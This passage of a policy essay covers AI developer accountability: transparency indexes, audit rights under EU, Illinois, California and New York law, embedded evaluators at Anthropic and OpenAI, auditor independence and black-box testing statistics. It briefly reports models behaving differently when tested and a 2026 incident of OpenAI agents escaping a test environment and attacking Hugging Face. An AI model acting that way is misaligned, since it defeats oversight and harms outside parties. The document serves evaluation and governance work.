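# Holding AI Developers to Account Without Their Inside Information: Audit Rights, Incident Reporting and Liability for Harm

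## What AI developers withhold and what outsiders can still learn

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train AI models and decide who may use or inspect them. Deployers are the businesses and public bodies that build those models into their own products or work, such as a bank's help line or a hospital's note-taking software. When a model harms someone, or looks as though it might, outsiders want to know what the developer tested, what it found and how it responded. The developer usually has the answers but often doesn't have to share them. Regulators, courts and legislators have three tools that work, to differing degrees, without the developer's goodwill: a legal right to audit, a duty to report incidents, and liability for harm.

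How much an outsider can check depends on the kind of access they have. A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and examine its internal computations, which is called white-box access. An ordinary customer has black-box access, and can only send inputs and see outputs. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and some laws define them by the computing power used to train them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

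### What developers hold back, and the reasons they give

Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights secret. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Developers that release weights may still withhold other information. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the training-data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

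Developers also say little about which websites, licensed archives, user conversations and machine-written text went into training. They publish test scores, but seldom the prompts and code others would need to repeat the tests. They keep the logs of what users asked and what the model did, as well as their own records of incidents, meaning events in which a system's behavior caused or could have caused harm.

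Some models never reach the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe companies that run advanced systems in-house to write code and speed up research, often in "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Outsiders can learn about a public chatbot from user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but they have none of these sources for a model that only employees use.

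The usual justifications are trade secrets, security and users' privacy. A competitor could copy a data recipe. A thief with the weights could strip out the safeguards, and a detailed account of a vulnerability could guide an attacker. Logs contain things that people typed in confidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, answered each objection:

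- On trade secrets, a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it can give more sensitive material to a government that handles it securely.
- On security, developers can describe risks in general terms, and can warn those able to fix a specific flaw before announcing it more widely.
- On privacy, most of the information that outsiders want contains no personal data, though detailed usage records and internal training data may.

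The California Report also argued that the industry is still so immature that it could disclose more with little or no harm to these other interests. That seems right for the amount of computing power used or the results of risk tests. The argument is much less persuasive for model weights, which nobody can take back once they are public, but the report did not ask developers to publish them.

### What the Transparency Index found

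The most systematic evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have run since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build applications. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and each company could then contest its scores.

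The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. On average, companies earned 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data, 25% on how people use their models, 26% on computing power and 32% on risks. Four of the thirteen companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough for others to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or training on the answers.

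The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in disclosure. Wan and colleagues rewrote the Index between the two editions, and half as many companies submitted reports. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The low 2025 average is a firmer finding than the drop. It covers models from the first half of 2025, before any of the state laws discussed below took effect.

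Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding some items, yet both described how they protect their weights from theft, which is also a security matter. Wan and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits is another motive. They infer that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that published risk findings could encourage lawsuits from people harmed by those risks. IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but it is weaker evidence of what a frontier developer would lose by disclosing as much. IBM put the whole cost of its model at about $10 million, and developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most.

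A point on the Index also means only that a company disclosed something. Nobody checked whether the disclosure was true.

### What outsiders can see, compel or only request

Suppose a pharmacy builds a developer's model into its app, and the app tells a customer to take ten times the correct dose. The customer can see the answer and feel its effects. A researcher can put the same question to the model a thousand times and count the errors. Anyone can observe this kind of information, and there is a fair amount of it. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counted a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, though that figure is a poor guide to the true number because it depends on what people notice and report. Even outside testing can depend on the developer allowing it. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, so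 researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

To learn whether the developer knew about the dosing errors, outsiders would need its test results and earlier complaints, which are internal records they will see only if a law or a court order compels disclosure. Current laws require limited disclosure. California and New York require the same published safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states also require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Kwon and Casper note that these summaries don't include the underlying test data, and they contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and have live monitoring data.

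Everything else reaches the public because the developer chose to release it. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million user conversations. Such disclosures can be valuable, but the developer picks the subject and can stop at any time. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to be "extremely transparent" and a similar statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Ritchie then asks their companies for one number they already have, the computing power used to train each model.

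### When each tool acts, and how far it depends on the developer

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based check against a set standard. They distinguish it from transparency. A company can publish a great deal that no one can verify, and an auditor can examine a system the public knows almost nothing about. They also observe that outsiders seldom find a company's internal audits credible, partly because the company rarely shares the results. An audit right is a legal power to test or inspect, which the developer may not refuse. It is mainly useful before harm occurs. In the pharmacy case, an auditor might have found the dosing error before the app launched.

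Incident reporting requires the developer to tell a public authority what happened within hours or days of an event, so that the authority can warn others who use the same model. Liability allows a court to order the developer to pay once someone has been injured. The prospect of paying may also make a developer more careful beforehand, depending on how likely it thinks a successful claim is.

The audit right goes furthest towards solving the information problem, because an auditor can either compel access to weights, logs and test records or test the model from outside with little more than an account. Only compelled access works for a model that the developer has not released, and the regulator must first know the model exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to establish that a system falls under its authority, but often cannot demand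 that information until it has established its authority. New York eases this difficulty by making large frontier developers register, though registration identifies the company and not the models it runs internally.

A reporting duty leaves much more to the developer, which detects the event, decides whether it meets the legal definition and writes the account. Without other reporters, a regulator is unlikely to notice when a developer fails to report an incident. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory in other fields, such as reactions to vaccines. They proposed combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. New York has adopted part of this approach. Its law provides a reporting channel for members of the public as well as developers, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

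Liability starts from an injury, which the developer cannot easily conceal from the person who suffers it. The pharmacy's customer can sue without a regulator's permission and may still have the app's answer on a phone. Winning is harder, because the customer may have to prove that the model was defective or the developer careless, and the best evidence of either is in the developer's files. Courts can order the developer to produce documents, but only after the customer has found a lawyer, filed a case and worked out what to ask for.

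### "Trust but verify"

Recent American state laws on frontier AI owe much to the debate over SB 1047, a failed California bill. The legislature passed it in 2024, and it would have required third-party audits and made developers liable for catastrophic harms, as Lawfare recounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of researchers for advice. The California Report, which they published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but proposed the principle of "trust but verify". Under this principle, the state should let developers explain how they manage the risks of their technology, because they understand it best, and independent parties should be able to check what they say.

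Verification was to come from outside evaluators, employees with legal protection when they raise concerns, and reports of harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues preferred independent evaluators to contractors hired by the developer because thousands of outsiders are willing to do the work, come from more varied backgrounds than the developer's own staff, and have no commercial tie to the company. To let them work, the California Report recommended a safe harbour, a legal promise that those who test in good faith will not face bans or lawsuits. It also cited the energy industry as a warning, because companies there did not fully share with policymakers what they knew about their products' effects on the climate.

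SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, put the principle into law unevenly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the act as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper likewise found no independent verification mechanism in either California's or New York's law. The critics have the stronger argument here, because a power to punish false statements is of limited use to an authority with no regular means of finding them. The Carnegie study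 itself concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor will check whether the developer complies with its own published safety framework, which is a narrower power than testing whatever the auditor chooses.

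None of the three state acts gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue, so they must rely on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. European Union law lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, imposes reporting duties, and covers software under the Product Liability Directive. The table shows where, as of December 2026, each tool existed or had a start date.

| | Audit right | Incident reporting | Liability for harm |
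|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | No mandatory audit | Within 15 days | General tort law |
| **New York** | No mandatory audit | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | General tort law |
| **Illinois** | Yearly independent audit, from January 2028 | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | General tort law |
| **European Union** | Evaluation by the Commission | Duty to report serious incidents | Strict liability for defective products |

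## Giving auditors a legal right to enter, test and publish

The European Union and Illinois both have laws that let outsiders examine AI developers, but they differ on almost every point. In Illinois, the developer will hire its own auditor, whereas the European Commission, the EU's executive, can appoint experts and demand a model's weights. Anyone drafting an audit right has to decide who holds it, what triggers an audit, what the audit covers, who selects and pays the auditor, who controls publication, and what the penalty is for refusal.

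Developers have begun to admit some evaluators voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The resulting agreements show people drafting an audit law how much access is practicable and which powers developers keep when no law decides the matter.

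### Who holds the right

A public authority is the obvious holder of this right, because it can punish a developer that refuses entry. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The detailed rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), took effect eight days later, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

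No federal law in the United States gives an equivalent power. Perez notes that a presidential order of June 2026 expressly does not authorize mandatory clearance of new models, and that OpenAI delayed one release at the government's request under voluntary agreements. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, the draft has one Republican backer and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

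The main arguments for private auditors are skill and speed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want both for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and capacity. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that governments currently struggle to provide the deep expertise and costly investment needed to govern AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision.

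A private auditor without legal backing can work only as long as the developer consents. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raised this objection to Amodei's proposal. Anthropic could revoke any authority over it held by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

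Drafters can provide for both legal force and expertise. Under the European model, the authority holds the power and can appoint outside experts to exercise it. This seems the better arrangement for any government that cannot hire enough specialists.

### What triggers an audit

Illinois's audits will take place on a fixed yearly schedule, so the state needs no grounds for suspicion and no developer can complain that officials have singled it out. But AI systems change much more often than once a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it.

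In the EU, the Commission may evaluate a model only on specific grounds. It may do so when the documents it has obtained do not settle whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. This concentrates scarce staff on the models that seem most worrying, but the Commission must first know enough about a model to be concerned, which is the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. The implementing regulation eases this problem a little by letting the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings, so it can examine a model without first accusing anyone of an infringement.

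Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor the things that change daily. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

Suppose the developer behind the pharmacy's app passes an audit in January and updates its model in March. If the update introduces a dosing error, an annual audit could not catch it until the following January, whereas a right triggered by releases would allow a check in March. A statute can make a scheduled date, a major release and an incident each sufficient grounds for an audit. The authority would then never have to prove suspicion before getting the information that might justify it.

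### What the right reaches

An auditor confined to the public version of a model sees little more than a customer does. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gives three reasons for giving auditors more access. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

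The European rules give the Commission very broad access to the model itself. It can ask for:

- access through an API, the software interface that paying customers use;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The developer may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

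The AI Act itself mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) welcomed the longer list because it should prevent drawn-out litigation over what the Commission may see. Uuk also wanted the rules to cover versions of a model without its safeguards, because these reveal its underlying abilities. The final text does not name these versions, but the employee-level clause should cover them wherever staff use them.

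It is less clear whether the power covers unreleased models. Stan describes it as covering them, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that a model it keeps for its own researchers falls outside the definition, and so the list of access methods does not apply to it. A drafter who wants to cover internal models should therefore name them expressly. The law could apply to any model the developer has trained or is using, whether or not it has been released.

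Auditors also need a legal right to see records and interview staff, because they can't learn from a model's weights what complaints the developer received. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors governance records, information about training and computing power, and interviews with staff. The Commission has a separate power to request documents, but the regulation's list of access methods does not mention interviews. METR's experience suggests that interviews matter. Its staff conducted about fifteen, alongside their review of internal data, to assess how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

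The law should also set how long an auditor has access. Uuk reports that evaluators broadly agree that their thoroughness depends heavily on how long they have access. The Commission sets time limits case by case, which gives it flexibility but leaves every deadline open to negotiation.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors. This is simple and costs the state nothing, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the client. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to commission regular audits from private firms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

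The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the comparison group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers made several changes at once, starting with assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team then measured the pollution again at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more when their readings agreed with the team's.

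Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had caught at most about one violator in eight. Their readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, with the reductions concentrated among the heaviest polluters.

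Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect both the audit and the company's conduct. It is weaker evidence about any single reform, because the researchers introduced most of them together. It is also hard to apply to AI, because evaluators still disagree about how to measure many of a frontier model's risks, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney against a numerical limit. But where AI auditors run repeatable tests, an authority can copy the Gujarat rechecks directly.

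Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of plants in Gujarat, an authority should rerun a random sample of tests within every audit. If it reruns a fifth of an auditor's tests, and the auditor has falsified ten results, the chance of rerunning at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it instead reviews a random fifth of all audits, a single dishonest audit has an 80% chance of escaping review.

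In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, as in the comparison group. The EU's arrangement is closer to the reformed version. The Commission selects experts through an open call or public procurement, or from a standing list or its scientific panel. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but cannot veto the selection. The regulation does not provide for a second team to recheck the experts' results.

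The EU's safeguards against conflicts of interest are weaker than its method of selecting experts. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk criticized the March 2026 draft of these rules as narrower than those of comparable EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for drug companies within the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare interests from the previous five years. The draft also omitted research funding, free computing power and advisory roles. The final regulation added a compulsory declaration of interests and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. It did not adopt Uuk's proposed 12-month ban on joining a developer after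 an evaluation, so an expert can still review a company while hoping to be hired by it.

Voluntary evaluators have tried to solve the payment problem by refusing payment. METR took no money from Anthropic for the study of research speed, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of their models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which the nonprofit research lab accepts no fee and OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and temporary workspace. But OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Background checks are reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but it would be safer for a public authority to conduct them, because a developer could use the same power to keep out its most persistent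 critics.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges replies that social ties matter too, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

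METR's published work is some evidence on the other side. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to publish that. But we cannot tell from one critical review what METR might leave unsaid, and Gujarat's auditors did not appear dishonest until someone repeated their measurements.

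Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund that the authority controls, would be the closest equivalent of Gujarat's central pool.

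### Who controls publication

An audit that only the developer reads can still lead to improvements, and confidentiality may encourage the developer's staff to speak frankly. But customers, legislators, injured people and other developers learn nothing from it. Publishing it in full, however, carries the security risks that developers cite.

The European rules mostly protect secrecy. Uuk pointed out that the March draft did not require the results of evaluations to be published, and the final regulation does not either. The Commission may disclose information that a company calls confidential if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object, but it is never required to. Uuk proposed a compulsory summary of each evaluation's findings, with genuine trade secrets removed.

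Some voluntary agreements go further than the law in this respect. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR has six people at Anthropic and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

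Even without a veto, a developer's power to redact can severely limit what the public is able to check. METR's study of research speed estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has METR's conclusion but little of the material needed to check the reasoning. Anthropic may have had good grounds for each redaction, but outsiders can't judge that either.

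OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce has also agreed to publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not see those about internal models, even if they include the most serious problem.

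Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

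A statute could combine the better parts of these arrangements. The auditor would write the report and send the authority a complete copy. The developer would have a fixed period to propose redactions on grounds listed in the law, such as security or trade secrets, and the authority would decide any dispute. The published version would briefly describe each passage removed, as the Commission can already require when companies claim confidentiality in its proceedings. The auditor would also state whether the missing evidence affected the conclusions. Transluce has kept the right to tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions affect its conclusions.

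### What refusal costs

A developer that denies the Commission access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could pay up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, while one with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Tying the maximum fine to turnover makes it harder for the largest developers to treat it as an ordinary business expense.

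Collecting the fine takes time. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm CMS, noted that the draft had allowed 14. The developer can also inspect the Commission's file and challenge a decision in court. A fine several years away may give a company that wants to launch a model next month little reason to grant access.

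Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. A blocked launch could cost a developer more than the fine. Uuk objected that limiting these measures to the period before proceedings was arbitrary, but the final text keeps the restriction.

The EU lacks a clear daily penalty for continued refusal, which would give developers a reason to comply sooner. Uuk found that neither the AI Act nor the draft regulation stated when the Commission could impose such a penalty or how large it could be, and the final regulation mentions these payments only in its rules on time limits. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms, allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the developer with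 €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, and the total would exceed the maximum 3% fine after 219 days.

A developer that refuses a voluntary evaluator's request risks only bad publicity. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six-week evaluation, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo used that right less than three weeks after announcing the four-month pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models might act against users. Public criticism may embarrass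 a company into offering more access, but Apollo cannot compel OpenAI to provide it.

The table compares the European right with two of the voluntary agreements.

| | European Commission | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Commission appoints experts; developer may object | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI approves each team member |
| **Access** | Can include everything employees have | Employee-like | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
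| **Publication** | No duty to publish findings | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions | Transluce publishes, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| **Cost of refusal** | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible interim measures | Bad publicity | Bad publicity; complaint to a board committee |

### How New York City's hiring law failed

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI on a smaller scale. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must commission an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

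For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents as job applicants would. Of the 391 employers they examined, 18 had posted an audit (about 5%) and 13 had posted a notice (about 3%). The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law. The duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's narrow interpretation, this means that the tool's score is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this test and need not tell anyone if it decides the tool does not. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, has lawfully avoided the duty or is ignoring the law.

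In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) later found that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Those who tried might not have got through, because the city's help line misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

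Small fines were probably not the main problem. The law allows up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer as much as $546,500. But even a fine that large is little deterrent to an employer that expects nobody to check.

An AI audit law can avoid this result by requiring every developer above a set threshold to register and state, with reasons, whether the duty applies to it. Failing to file this statement would then be a violation, which an authority could detect by comparing a list of developers above the threshold with a list of those that had filed. The authority should be able to verify independently who meets the threshold, since developers that judge their own coverage could avoid the duty in the same way as New York's employers. The authority also needs its own inspection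 program, because people affected by a hidden system will rarely know enough to complain.

### Secrets, scarce auditors and cost

Developers' most serious objection is that auditors could leak secrets or give thieves another way to steal the weights. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. For the most sensitive material, they suggest giving access to only some of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Software could also summarize some information so that auditors never handle the original. The EU's experts must accept a duty of confidentiality, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

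These replies are convincing for documents and test results. For the weights, a prudent law would let auditors work only on the developer's machines and forbid them from copying the weights. Some risk would remain, as it does with every employee who has the same access.

The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. By November the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and addressed one question at one company. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks a year, enough work for twelve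 full-time evaluators. A complete audit would have to answer many more questions.

Brundage and colleagues would increase the supply of auditors through accreditation, with different grades for different kinds of work, and through consortia that pool specialists. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. They warn that rapid growth could reduce auditing to box-ticking. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that carry out AI evaluations and would gain from a larger market, so their estimates of demand call for care, though this does not make their account of the shortage wrong.

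Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer. Uuk proposed making the rules stricter over time. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from industry as long as they cut their current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. This is a sensible compromise for a new authority, provided it publishes each expert's history and does not send people to audit their former employer.

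To limit costs, Brundage and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the confidence each audit needs to provide, and automating tests wherever possible. They define four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. The second, for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to internal information and relies less on the company's word. The two highest are not yet feasible, and only at the top level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. Developers could not comply with a law that required the top level immediately, and trying to would be expensive.

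More modest audits look affordable. If each of the twelve evaluators in the earlier example cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and support, the total would be $6 million, or $1.2 million for each of the five developers. Even ten times as much would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing. The same amount could strain a developer with a few dozen employees, which is a good reason to limit the duty to large developers and scale any levy with their revenue.

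## Testing a model from outside

Someone with no legal power over a developer can still open an account and question its model. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products, and call these assessments "valuable but insufficient". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because a model's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves. What an auditor can prove this way depends mostly on how common a failure is and whether someone has hidden it.

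### From a claim to a result

An auditor needs a claim precise enough for a test to disprove. "The pharmacy's app is safe" is too vague. "The app gives a wrong dose in fewer than one in 1,000 answers to customers' dosing questions" specifies the system, the failure, the kind of question and the rate. The auditor should also record the date and the model version.

The test questions should resemble those that customers ask, in similar proportions. Matching them is often the weakest part of an outside test, because the pharmacy and the developer have the logs and the auditor does not. An auditor who writes clearly worded questions about common painkillers may get a reassuring result for an app whose customers mostly ask about children's doses in a second language. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that the way evaluators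 design their inputs biases the results of every black-box test. A regulator could reduce the problem by making the developer supply a random sample of real questions with personal details removed. The regulator would need the power to demand records, but not access to the model's weights.

The auditor should then fix the pass mark and the grading rules before asking any questions, because borderline failures are tempting to excuse once the result depends on them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) is a good example. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only queries.

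The researchers committed to the judging rules before the first run and published the finding that 60% of the 1,089 problem reports they could check failed those rules. In a later analysis, they found that most of the failed reports described real but small features of the models, while 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing they could find. Readers can give this analysis less weight because they know the researchers devised it after seeing the results.

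The auditor should put each question in a fresh conversation, use the settings that customers get and keep every answer. The report should give a range as well as a score. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. But its three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs contained only as much information as 24. Liu and Yang therefore reported a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. Treating the runs as independent would have given an interval of about 88% to 99%, which is too narrow.

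### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the app fails at a rate of *p*, and the auditor asks *n* independent questions. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

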